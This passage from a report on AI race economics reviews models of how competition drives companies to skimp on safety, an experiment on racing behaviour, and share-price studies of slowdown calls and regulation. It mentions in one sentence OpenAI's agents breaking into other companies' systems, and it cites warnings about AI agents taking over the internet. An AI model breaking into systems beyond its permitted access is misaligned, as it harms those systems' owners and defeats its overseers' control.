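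More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity at half its maximum and skill varying between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

### What a month of delay has to be worth

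A company that comes second in AI still has customers and a product, so losing is rarely as bad as a disaster. Gan (2026) accounts for this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and assigns a value to each month of delay. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the companies choose. If they use half of it for capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

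The hazard is the chance of a catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. If the hazards over a period add up to 1.39, the chance of a catastrophe in that period is 75 percent, because the chance of avoiding one is e^(−1.39), or 25 percent.

Delay gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes the world for longer to the models it already has. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the total hazard. This result depends on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. If it did not, delay would only add exposure, so a racing company would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

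Four quantities decide whether a company accepts a delay:

- **N** is the number of companies, which is 3.
- **r** is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent, or 3 percent a year.
- **κ** (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps a company win the commercial prize, meaning leadership of the market. Each month's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. At the baseline value of 0.075, a head start of one year multiplies them by about 2.5.
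- **π** is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain together, which is 0.5. For example, the prize could be worth 3 while each company is worth 1 without it.

Suppose one company delays by a month and the other two do not. Waiting lowers its expected value by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. Because the prize is worth 3, this lowers its expected value by another 0.05, which is 2.5 percent of the original 2 (its own worth of 1 plus a one-in-three chance of 3). This second loss is κ(N−1)π/N. The two losses add up to 2.75 percent.

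In return, the company gets a better chance of surviving to enjoy its gains. Let V be the amount by which a month's delay by all the companies would cut the total hazard. One company accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so its own delay cuts the total by V/3. This raises its expected value by the same percentage. It therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent. Multiplying both sides by the number of companies gives the general condition:

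V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With the baseline numbers, the right-hand side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or 8.25 percent a month.

Under a common rule every company arrives a month later, so nobody's odds of winning change. The companies also count the whole reduction in hazard instead of a third each. Their only loss from the delay is the wait itself, so they accept it if V is at least r, which is 0.25 percent a month. A racing company therefore requires 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as it would if the companies decided together.

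### What happens to a company that slows alone

Gan calculated how far companies would slow down in different situations. The common rule is the one that earns the companies the most in total, without counting harm to others.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
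| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One company follows the rule alone | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | 69 months (rivals 20) | 57% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Even a research share of 0.06 percent eventually supports a lot of research, because compute keeps growing. After 69 months the companies would have almost 3,000 times as much compute as at the start. A government might not accept a delay of more than four years. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

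The company that follows the rule alone achieves about 27 percent of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. Most of this comes from removing its own third of the hazard. If its rivals did not react, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61 percent. Because they slow down a little, it is 57 percent. Less drastic restraint also achieves less when only one company adopts it. If one company cuts its research share to 10 percent, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

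In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff drops by about a fifth, even allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe. Each rival's payoff roughly doubles, because it faces less danger and one fewer competitor. If a common rule slowed all three companies, each one's payoff would more than triple.

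Each company races harder when there are more competitors, because it is responsible for a smaller part of the total hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. The safety gain a company requires to delay by a month rises from 5.0 percent with two companies to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard stays the same regardless of the number of companies. If each new company brought its own hazard, individual companies might slow down as others joined, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan tried, from one company to five.

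Devoting more compute to safety reduces the risk only partly while companies are racing, because safety research makes speed less dangerous and so lets them move faster. If every company had to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent, racing companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, it would be 4 percent.

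Gan applies this to safety audits like those six companies promised in the White House Accord of September 2026. Audits might lead companies to spend more on safety or to get better results from what they spend. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66 percent. The audits would still be worth having, but they would not reduce what a company gains by getting ahead.

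The last remedy in the model is full publication. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all would have the same knowledge and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also add to a hazard that they all fully shared. The companies would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone setting a limit. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. A company that published alone would also get nothing in return for its findings, so this remedy too would require an agreement among the companies.

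### How much the assumptions decide

Gan uses a range of 25 to 75 percent for the chance of catastrophe. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 25 percent is another group of forecasters' estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. In surveys, the median AI researcher puts the risk lower, at 5 to 10 percent, but without assuming a rapid takeoff.

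| | High-risk case | Low-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when companies race | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Hazard cut a racing company demands per month of delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| The same, as a multiple of what a common rule demands | 33 | 6.9 |
| Part of the difference in risk due to the contest for the prize | 65% | 44% |

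The last row is an average because the contest's importance depends on what else changes. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, companies in the high-risk case would spend only 0.33 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. That would close 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If instead each company first had to count all the hazard its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 percent with the contest still going on. Ending the contest would then close only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the harm it does gives every private benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that harm.

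The contest's large role in the model results partly from how Gan set its strength, κ, which nobody has measured. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research and calculated how strong the contest must be to make that their best choice. At that share, a month's delay would cut the hazard by 8.3 percent. Waiting costs and the neglect of harm to rivals explain only 0.75 percent, so Gan attributed the rest to the contest, though it would include the effect of any other reason for haste.

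One such reason is that managers may not believe in the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent, a month's delay would cut the hazard by only 0.63 percent. That is less than 0.75 percent, so companies would spend more than half their compute on research even with no prize to compete for. Below a chance of about 12 percent, no value of κ fits the assumed behaviour. A company may therefore be racing in response to its rivals or because its managers think the risk is low. Managers who think the risk is low would see little point in a common rule.

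Investor pressure is another possible reason, but the model includes it only through a low discount rate of 3 percent a year. At 10 percent, the rate used in the earlier example of a delayed release, waiting and neglected harm would account for 2.5 of the 8.25 percentage points, and the contest for the other 5.75. The model also leaves out lenders, the share price, and compute bills that fall due during a delay.

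The model's biggest omission is the money companies earn along the way. A company that spends 95 percent of its compute on research and 5 percent on safety has none left for customers, and no real company could do this for 15 months. Under the common rule, almost 95 percent of the compute would be available for customers, and companies might make a lot of money from their existing AI models. This suggests that the model exaggerates both how hard companies would race and how much a slowdown would cost them. But a company with an outdated AI model loses customers well before anyone reaches the second milestone, which makes slowing down alone more expensive than the model allows.

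The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain. If early arrival mattered half as much as in the baseline, racing companies would spend 8 percent of their compute on research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. The direction of the gap is much more certain. Even without a contest, each of three companies would require three times as large a safety gain to accept a month's delay as the three would if they decided together, because each counts only a third of the harm. This argument assumes that delay reduces the danger, but it doesn't depend on the value of κ.

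### When companies can watch each other

Companies in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep to it, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish a rival for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, described earlier, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

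The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. When the risk is low, both firms race because they earn more that way than by keeping to the pace of safety research. At intermediate risk, they face the trust dilemma of the second payoff table near the start, where both would earn more by keeping to that pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. When the risk is high, it is no longer stable for both firms to race forever, because the leading firm would gain by pausing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

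The boundaries between these cases depend on three numbers. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Safety knowledge advances at speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. The firms can sustain a safe pace once the hazard from racing reaches (1−g)(α−β), and endless racing stops being stable above (1−g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

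Faster safety research thus makes restraint easier, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research encouraged companies to speed up. The results differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid all danger by staying exactly level with safety knowledge, so progress in safety lets them grow faster without risk. Gan's companies always face some danger, and better safety research reduces the danger that further delay would remove.

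The models also differ on the effect of openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's, restraint is harder at intermediate risk when progress is hidden, so firms benefit when outside evaluators reveal it. The results differ because a team in the older model chooses only once, after learning how close the race is, while a team in the newer one can respond if a rival speeds up, and the rival knows this in advance.

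AI companies watch each other and adjust, so the newer model seems to fit them better. But retaliation could easily come too late, because in Gan's baseline three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month race.

### Many rivals and fixed budgets

A company may also have to take resources from safety to go faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed and less on safety. The first AI at human level or above then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

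In their model, firms can expect to gain from reaching their goal if fewer than a critical number of them compete. With more firms, they can expect to lose, but they race anyway. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. The explanation is also convenient for them because it lets each company blame the others for its haste.

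Giving each firm more resources makes the outcome more dangerous when there are more firms than the critical number, but can make it safer when there are fewer, because they put part of the increase into safety. Limiting companies' compute could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few serious competitors.

The three models that vary the number of competitors mostly agree that more competitors mean more danger, except when skill is privately known. They agree less about what one company can achieve by holding back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution, which they say can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. When one company slows, the others become more likely to win. A month's lead can then improve their chances by more than before, but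 it adds less in proportion to what they already expect to earn. The rivals slow too only if the second effect is larger, which requires the prize to be worth more than N(N−2) times what each company has without it, where N is the number of companies.

With two companies this threshold is zero, so a rival always slows in response. With three companies, rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than 3 times as much. The baseline prize is exactly at that threshold, so small steps get no response. With four the threshold is 8, and rivals facing the baseline prize would speed up. A company that hopes to lead by example therefore has the best chance with only one serious rival. With several, it should expect little unless it persuades them to bind themselves as well.

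### How people behave in a simulated race

All these models assume that companies calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, the experiment whose payoffs served as an example earlier, tested how people behave. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Half were women, their average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African.

Each participant ran an imaginary company against one other person. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The winner's prize was worth £2, while a single round paid at most about 5 pence. Unsafe choices could cost the winner, but not the loser, everything earned in the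 race. The chance of this grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would choose the safe option more often at 90 percent than at 60, but this did not happen. They added the 10 percent group later. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

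People also took more risks than their own interests justified. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* finds that only one of the four simple strategies it compares is stable, which is choosing the safe option first and then copying the rival's last move. Two players using this strategy would never choose the unsafe option, but the participants chose it more than half the time.

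The effect of falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each further step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice, equivalent to a rise from 50 to 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis excludes players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option themselves, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers also looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

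The rival's last move mattered much more. A player whose rival had just chosen the unsafe option had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing it too. Each choice depends on everything that happened before it, so this figure may overstate how much people were copying. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would act without one. The danger in the experiment fell only on the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, which might make real companies more careful. Still, the participants seem to have behaved more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which respond to each other, than like companies that choose a speed once and keep to it. If company managers behave similarly, one company's restraint or haste could spread to others.

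## What share prices show about slowing down and regulation

Managers would find it easier to slow down if investors did not value their companies less for it. Researchers can use share prices to check whether investors do this, because prices change within minutes when investors learn that AI may advance more slowly or that a government plans to restrict it. But prices also move every day for unrelated reasons, so researchers need to isolate the effect of one piece of news.

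### How an event study works

An event study estimates what a piece of news was worth to investors. The researcher looks at how a share moved before the news, often over about a year, and works out how closely it followed the market. This gives an expected return for the day of the news, which is the price change that the market's own movement would predict. The abnormal return is the rest of the change. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the usual formula:

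abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent.

Suppose a chipmaker's share has an α of 0.1 percent and a β of 1.5. On the day of the news the market falls by 1 percent, so the expected return is 0.1 − 1.5 = −1.4 percent. The share falls by 4 percent, so its abnormal return is −2.6 percent. The researcher then compares this with the abnormal returns of similar companies that the news should not affect. If their average was −0.6 percent, something else probably lowered such shares that day, and the news accounts for only the remaining −2.0 percent. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a loss of $2 billion.

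Researchers often add up abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors can be slow to understand it. *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023), a study of data protection fines, counted from five days before each fine to five days after. The result can depend on which days are counted. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) dates most of the price movement to 24–27 January, after outside analysts had studied the model and figures on its use had circulated. A researcher who checked only the days next to the release would have missed most of the movement. A longer period catches slow reactions but also includes more unrelated news.

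An abnormal return also combines the size of an effect with how likely investors think it is. A fall of 2 percent could mean investors are certain of a 2 percent loss, or that they now see a one-in-ten chance of a 20 percent loss.

### The trading of 14 September 2026

Amodei published his call for slower gains in capability on Saturday 12 September 2026. Altman and other heads of AI companies backed it before US markets opened on Monday. The closing figures below come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) and three news reports: Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

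| Shares | Change at the close |
|---|---|
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −3.4% |
| AMD (AI chips) | −4% |
| Micron, Sandisk (memory and storage) | about −5% |
| ASML (chipmaking machines) | −6% |
| Arm, Marvell, Applied Materials (chip design and equipment) | −7.1% to −9.7% |
| SoftBank (investor in OpenAI) | −10.7% |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | −2% |
| US communication services sector (includes Alphabet and Meta) | +2.8% |
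| Intuit, Adobe, Autodesk (software) | +5.3% to +7.8% |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta (cybersecurity) | +12% to +14% |
| S&P 500 index of large US companies | −0.5% |

Most of the largest cloud companies did not fall with the chipmakers. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in morning trading Google's parent company Alphabet rose almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, while Amazon fell about 1.6 percent. Prices moved a good deal later in the day. AMD, for example, was down at least 5 percent in the morning and recovered slightly by the close. Judging by the closing figures for each sector, Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, because they make up most of the communication services sector by value. The sector figures are less informative about Microsoft, which is in the same sector as Nvidia.

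A rough event study calculation suggests that Nvidia's shares fell by more than the market's decline that day would explain. If they usually move twice as much as the market, their expected return was about −1.0 percent, which leaves an abnormal return of about −2.4 percent. But this is a single day, and the chipmakers' shares were all reacting to the same news, so their losses are closer to one independent observation than to eight or nine.

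Investors had other reasons to sell. Fighting in the Middle East had raised oil prices, and Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel before closing at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, the annual return they offer a buyer, reached 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years. Traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates two days later. Higher interest rates tend to hurt fast-growing companies most, because more of their profits lie far in the future.

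These pressures do not explain the pattern very well. By the close, oil was only 1 percent above Friday's price, and the ten-year yield had risen from 4.96 to 4.98 percent. Software and cybersecurity companies also depend on distant profits, yet many of their shares rose sharply. Oil and interest rates may well explain some of the market's overall fall, but they are little reason to sell Nvidia and buy Adobe.

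Some companies' shares may have moved for other reasons. Altman had said OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, which delays a payoff for SoftBank, so the fall in SoftBank's shares is weak evidence of the slowdown's own effect. Amodei's essay also warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and cybersecurity companies could gain from that danger even if nobody slowed down.

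### Why cloud companies might gain from a slowdown

Nvidia earns money when other companies build data centres, whereas Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay to build them. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the cloud companies would stop building and "just digest what they have". Amazon similarly built fewer warehouses after the pandemic and kept using the ones it had, and its cash flow surged.

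Suppose a cloud company takes in $200 billion a year from its operations after running costs and spends $150 billion of that on new data centres, leaving $50 billion. If it halves that spending, it has $125 billion left in the first year without losing any current sales. In later years it will have fewer data centres to rent out, so the cut benefits shareholders only if the ones it didn't build would have earned less than they cost. Investors who bought Alphabet and Meta shares that morning may have doubted that all the planned construction would earn back its cost.

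A company with such doubts could cut its spending without waiting for a slowdown, but it would risk losing customers to rivals that kept building. Luria expected the cloud companies to stop together, and described the choice as either everybody racing or everybody agreeing to slow. The rise in their shares therefore suggests that some investors would welcome a slowdown that binds everyone, but it doesn't show that they would reward Alphabet for slowing down alone. The cloud companies may still resist a common rule less than their spending suggests, while chipmakers have a clear reason to oppose one.

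The analyst Dan Ives suggested instead that Meta and the software companies would use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. That fits Meta's gain but not the chipmakers' fall, because a company trying to catch up would keep buying chips. Neither explanation fits both Amazon and Google. Both companies own part of Anthropic and sell it compute, but one's shares fell and the other's rose.

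Nvidia's fall was modest partly because investors doubted that a slowdown would happen. Luria pointed out that no company had announced a halt to training. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a considerable new risk for chipmakers but did not expect a fundamental slowdown, because leading AI companies had recently committed to large new investments. The size of the fall alone does not show how much investors think a real slowdown would hurt Nvidia, because the fall also depends on how likely they think a slowdown is. If they put the chance at one in ten, an abnormal fall of 2.4 percent implies that Nvidia would lose about 24 percent of its value in a slowdown. At even odds, the implied loss is about 5 percent.

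### How investors respond to faster progress

If investors value speed, shares of companies that benefit from AI should rise when a new model is released. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) tests this with major releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it separates from other developers' releases. It ranks companies by how strongly their shares usually move with AI shares overall, then compares the abnormal returns of the most and least sensitive companies around each release. It concludes that the ranking captures how sensitive a company is to economically important AI developments. This fits the claim that investors reward progress at the frontier, although any gain is spread over many companies and may not go to the one that released the model.

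A rival's release can have the opposite effect. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* also covers Kimi K3, another Chinese model, whose release moved prices immediately. AI developers that sold similar models and had no other equally strong business lost the most. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi lost little, even though each controls a large AI laboratory. A company with a search engine or a shopping site can apparently withstand falling behind for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling models, so investors would probably punish them harder for a delay that let a rival pass them.

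AI progress also makes some companies less valuable. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports an event study of news about AI agents in early 2026, in which share prices fell most among service companies whose revenue the agents most directly threatened. The study is exploratory, but it is consistent with what happened in September, when software companies that had lost value over fears of AI competition gained from talk of a slowdown. Shareholders therefore do not all benefit from faster AI progress. A pension fund that owns the whole market may hold about as many shares that would gain from a slower pace as shares that would lose.

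Investors also do not automatically welcome a company's plans to use AI. Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 AI announcements made between 2015 and 2024 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index. Share prices fell by an average of 0.176 percent over three days, which is a loss of €88 million for a company worth €50 billion. The reaction was less negative when the company named a specific technology, worked with AI specialists or made its announcement after the release of ChatGPT. Mentioning EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference.

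The average loss is small, and most of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models. Investors may also have objected to a project's cost rather than to AI itself. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will pay for anything that promises faster AI adoption.

### How investors respond to rules

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that regulates AI more strictly where its use is riskier. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Chen, Wang and Zhou (2026), is an event study of how share prices responded to the proposal. Companies that had a deeper presence in the EU and were also hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns than others when the proposal came out.

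Chen and colleagues attribute this to what they call jurisdictional capital, or experience with a region's rules. A company that already knows how to satisfy European regulators can comply more easily than its competitors, so a new rule improves its position. The details fit this explanation. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience, and neither size nor lobbying accounted for it. The companies also later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had less of a presence there.

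A company can have higher returns than its competitors and still lose value. If its shares fell by 0.5 percent while theirs fell by 1 percent, it would count as a winner in such a comparison. The study is therefore better evidence that a rule can favour some companies over others than that it made any of them richer. A relative advantage may be enough to win over part of an industry. Lü suspects that leading AI companies favour strict standards because of their size, but in the European case experience with regulation seems to have mattered more.

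*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) found that regulation lowered the value of the US companies most involved with AI. Shen sorted companies into five groups by how often their managers and analysts mentioned AI in earnings calls. In the ten trading days after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, shares in the group that mentioned AI most trailed shares in the group that mentioned it least by 1.84 percent. In the same comparison after the launch of ChatGPT, the group that mentioned AI most led by 1.49 percent.

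Large companies accounted for much of the loss after the executive order, and small ones for much of the gain after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against the idea that regulation always protects big companies. The finding is compatible with the European result, because Shen compared companies by their attention to AI, while Chen and colleagues also considered companies' ties to the place making the rules.

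The most abrupt case was in Italy, where the data protection authority unexpectedly restricted ChatGPT over privacy violations on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked access from the country until 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared 228 Italian companies with 228 companies of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in the EU and in the UK. It classed information companies and professional, scientific and technical firms as highly exposed because ChatGPT could do or assist with many of their tasks.

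Within Italy, a portfolio of exposed companies fell 1.5 percent behind the others in the first three days and 5.48 percent behind over the whole ban. The main comparison is between the gap in Italy and the same gap abroad. By this measure, the ban cost exposed Italian companies about 9 percent of their value. More than half of that figure comes from abroad, where exposed companies outperformed the others by 4.7 percent during the same weeks. Small and young companies lost more than large and old ones, and the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

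A loss of 9 percent is too large to be the direct effect of four weeks without a chatbot. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a company with steady profits is worth about ten years of profit, so losing all profit for four weeks would lower its value by less than 1 percent. Employees could also get around the block with software that hid their location. Investors may instead have feared lasting restrictions on AI in Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest something similar, because they saw no clear recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

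The direction of the Italian result is more believable than its size. Other news may also have contributed to the result. The researchers checked whether exposed companies' shares react more to bad news about Italy, and found no such reaction when a credit rating agency lowered its outlook for the country in 2022. But the calculation gives large companies more weight, so news about a few of them could change the result. The abstract of the later journal version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, covers the effects on financial analysts and market efficiency but does not mention the 9 percent.

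The ban also took an existing product away from its users, whereas customers could keep the models they already had under the kind of limit that Amodei proposed. The Italian case is therefore better evidence of the cost of withdrawing AI than of the cost of delaying the next model.

### What share prices leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in September 2026, so the companies at the centre of the argument are missing from that day's figures. SoftBank and SpaceX are poor substitutes, since both have large businesses besides AI. OpenAI also had no share price to fall when its agents broke into other companies' systems in July. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November, so a delayed model or a serious accident at the company could provide a much more direct test.

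There is little evidence on how investors respond to accidents. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21 percent, but it covers only five US companies, so one company's collapse could account for most of it. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues examined 31 fines for data protection violations and concluded that some companies and their shareholders treat a fine as a price worth paying. That may be true, but it is hard to test with share prices. The largest fine, €746 million for Amazon, was less than 0.1 percent of the company's value, while its shares typically moved by nearly 2 percent in a day. An event study could not detect that loss even if investors deducted the full fine from the company's value.

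Even a precise estimate would leave out externalities. If releasing a model early adds $10 billion to a company's value and imposes $30 billion of expected harm on other people, the share price still rises. The risk of a global catastrophe is even harder to detect in share prices, because investors have little reason to bet on an event after which money would be of little use to them.

Companies' reports to investors have a similar gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors about such risks. The filings covered failures of AI systems far more often than harm to society, and companies seemed to close this gap for a type of harm only where someone could hold them accountable for it.

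## When customers make safety profitable

Customers can punish an AI company by taking their business elsewhere, without waiting for a court or a regulator. The strongest argument against the pessimists is based on this. A business that uses an unreliable AI model pays for the model's mistakes in refunds, fines and lost sales, so it should be willing to pay more for a safer one. The supplier can then make money by improving the model's safety.

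Tsoy (2026) turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One AI company, the provider, sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, its clients. In Tsoy's example, the clients are travel agencies that use the AI as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about the terms for cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge the agencies more if it makes such mistakes rarer.

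### Who pays for safety in the model

The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each client negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each client decides how much further safety training to do itself.
4. The clients decide how much to sell and compete for consumers.

A client's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained AI, and the rest is the cost of mistakes that more training could prevent. The client trains on k examples of its own, and n is the provider's number of examples, plus one to represent the AI's basic safety. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples suit a client's business less well than the client's own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider help a client as much as 100 of its own. A larger b means mistakes are more costly, and a larger β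 means training prevents them more quickly. If β is 0.5, four times as many examples halve the cost of preventable mistakes.

Each client has a target for the total number of examples and collects whatever the provider doesn't supply. If a client wants the equivalent of 500 examples and the provider supplies the equivalent of 100, the client collects another 400.

Competition gives clients an extra reason to spend on safety, because a client with fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Suppose five clients sell fairly similar products, at 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. By Tsoy's formulas, when one client gains $7 from lower costs, $4 of that comes from its rivals' profits and the industry gains only $3. The client counts the full $7, so with β at 0.5 it aims for 76 percent more examples than would maximize the industry's total profit. That is still slightly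 fewer than would be best when consumers' gains from cheaper products are also counted.

Adding competitors can make each client less careful, because each then has fewer sales to justify the cost of training. In the same example, going from two clients to five lowers each one's target by 22 percent.

The provider may spend too little, because it keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training by the provider would save five clients $1 million each. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and agree on a flat fee, the provider gets half of the saving, or $2.5 million. It will skip the training if it costs $3 million, even though the clients would save $5 million. The clients would be willing to pay for it together, but each negotiates alone, and only after the provider has decided what to spend.

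As long as clients make up for the safety training the provider neglects, their products are no less safe, but costs are higher because five companies each do work the provider could have done once. The products are less safe only if the best amount of training by the provider would have exceeded the clients' own targets.

The provider's incentive to improve safety grows with the number of clients, because each improvement benefits all of them. With enough clients, the provider does all the safety training itself. The argument is therefore more plausible for large AI companies such as Anthropic, which said it had more than 300,000 business customers in late 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*).

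### Minimum standards and subsidies

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the clients' products has no effect if it is below the level they already target. If it is higher, clients train more and the provider trains at least as much as before. Profits may rise if the standard leads the provider to do more of the training. But competing clients already spend more on safety than is best for their joint profit, so a strict standard usually costs them money, and some may stop using AI.

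When a standard requires the provider to train more, clients cut back on their own training, so the total stays the same until the provider's contribution exceeds the clients' target. A moderate standard can therefore raise the industry's profit without making any product safer. The clients gain, while the provider has to spend more than it would have chosen. A very strict standard makes products safer but might drive the provider out of the market.

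Subsidies can raise both safety and profits, at the public's expense. To make products safer, the government has to subsidize whoever does the last of the training. If clients still add training of their own, subsidizing them leads them to aim for a safer product, while subsidizing the provider only reduces the training they have to do. Once the provider does all the training, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

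Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce a standard perfectly. Real auditors would find this much harder, particularly with faults that appear only in rare situations.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a model in which a weak rule can make products less safe. A provider first raises safety to some level, and a client can then raise it further. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table applies the model's formulas to a case in which the two companies split revenue equally.

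| Rule | Provider adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Client's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
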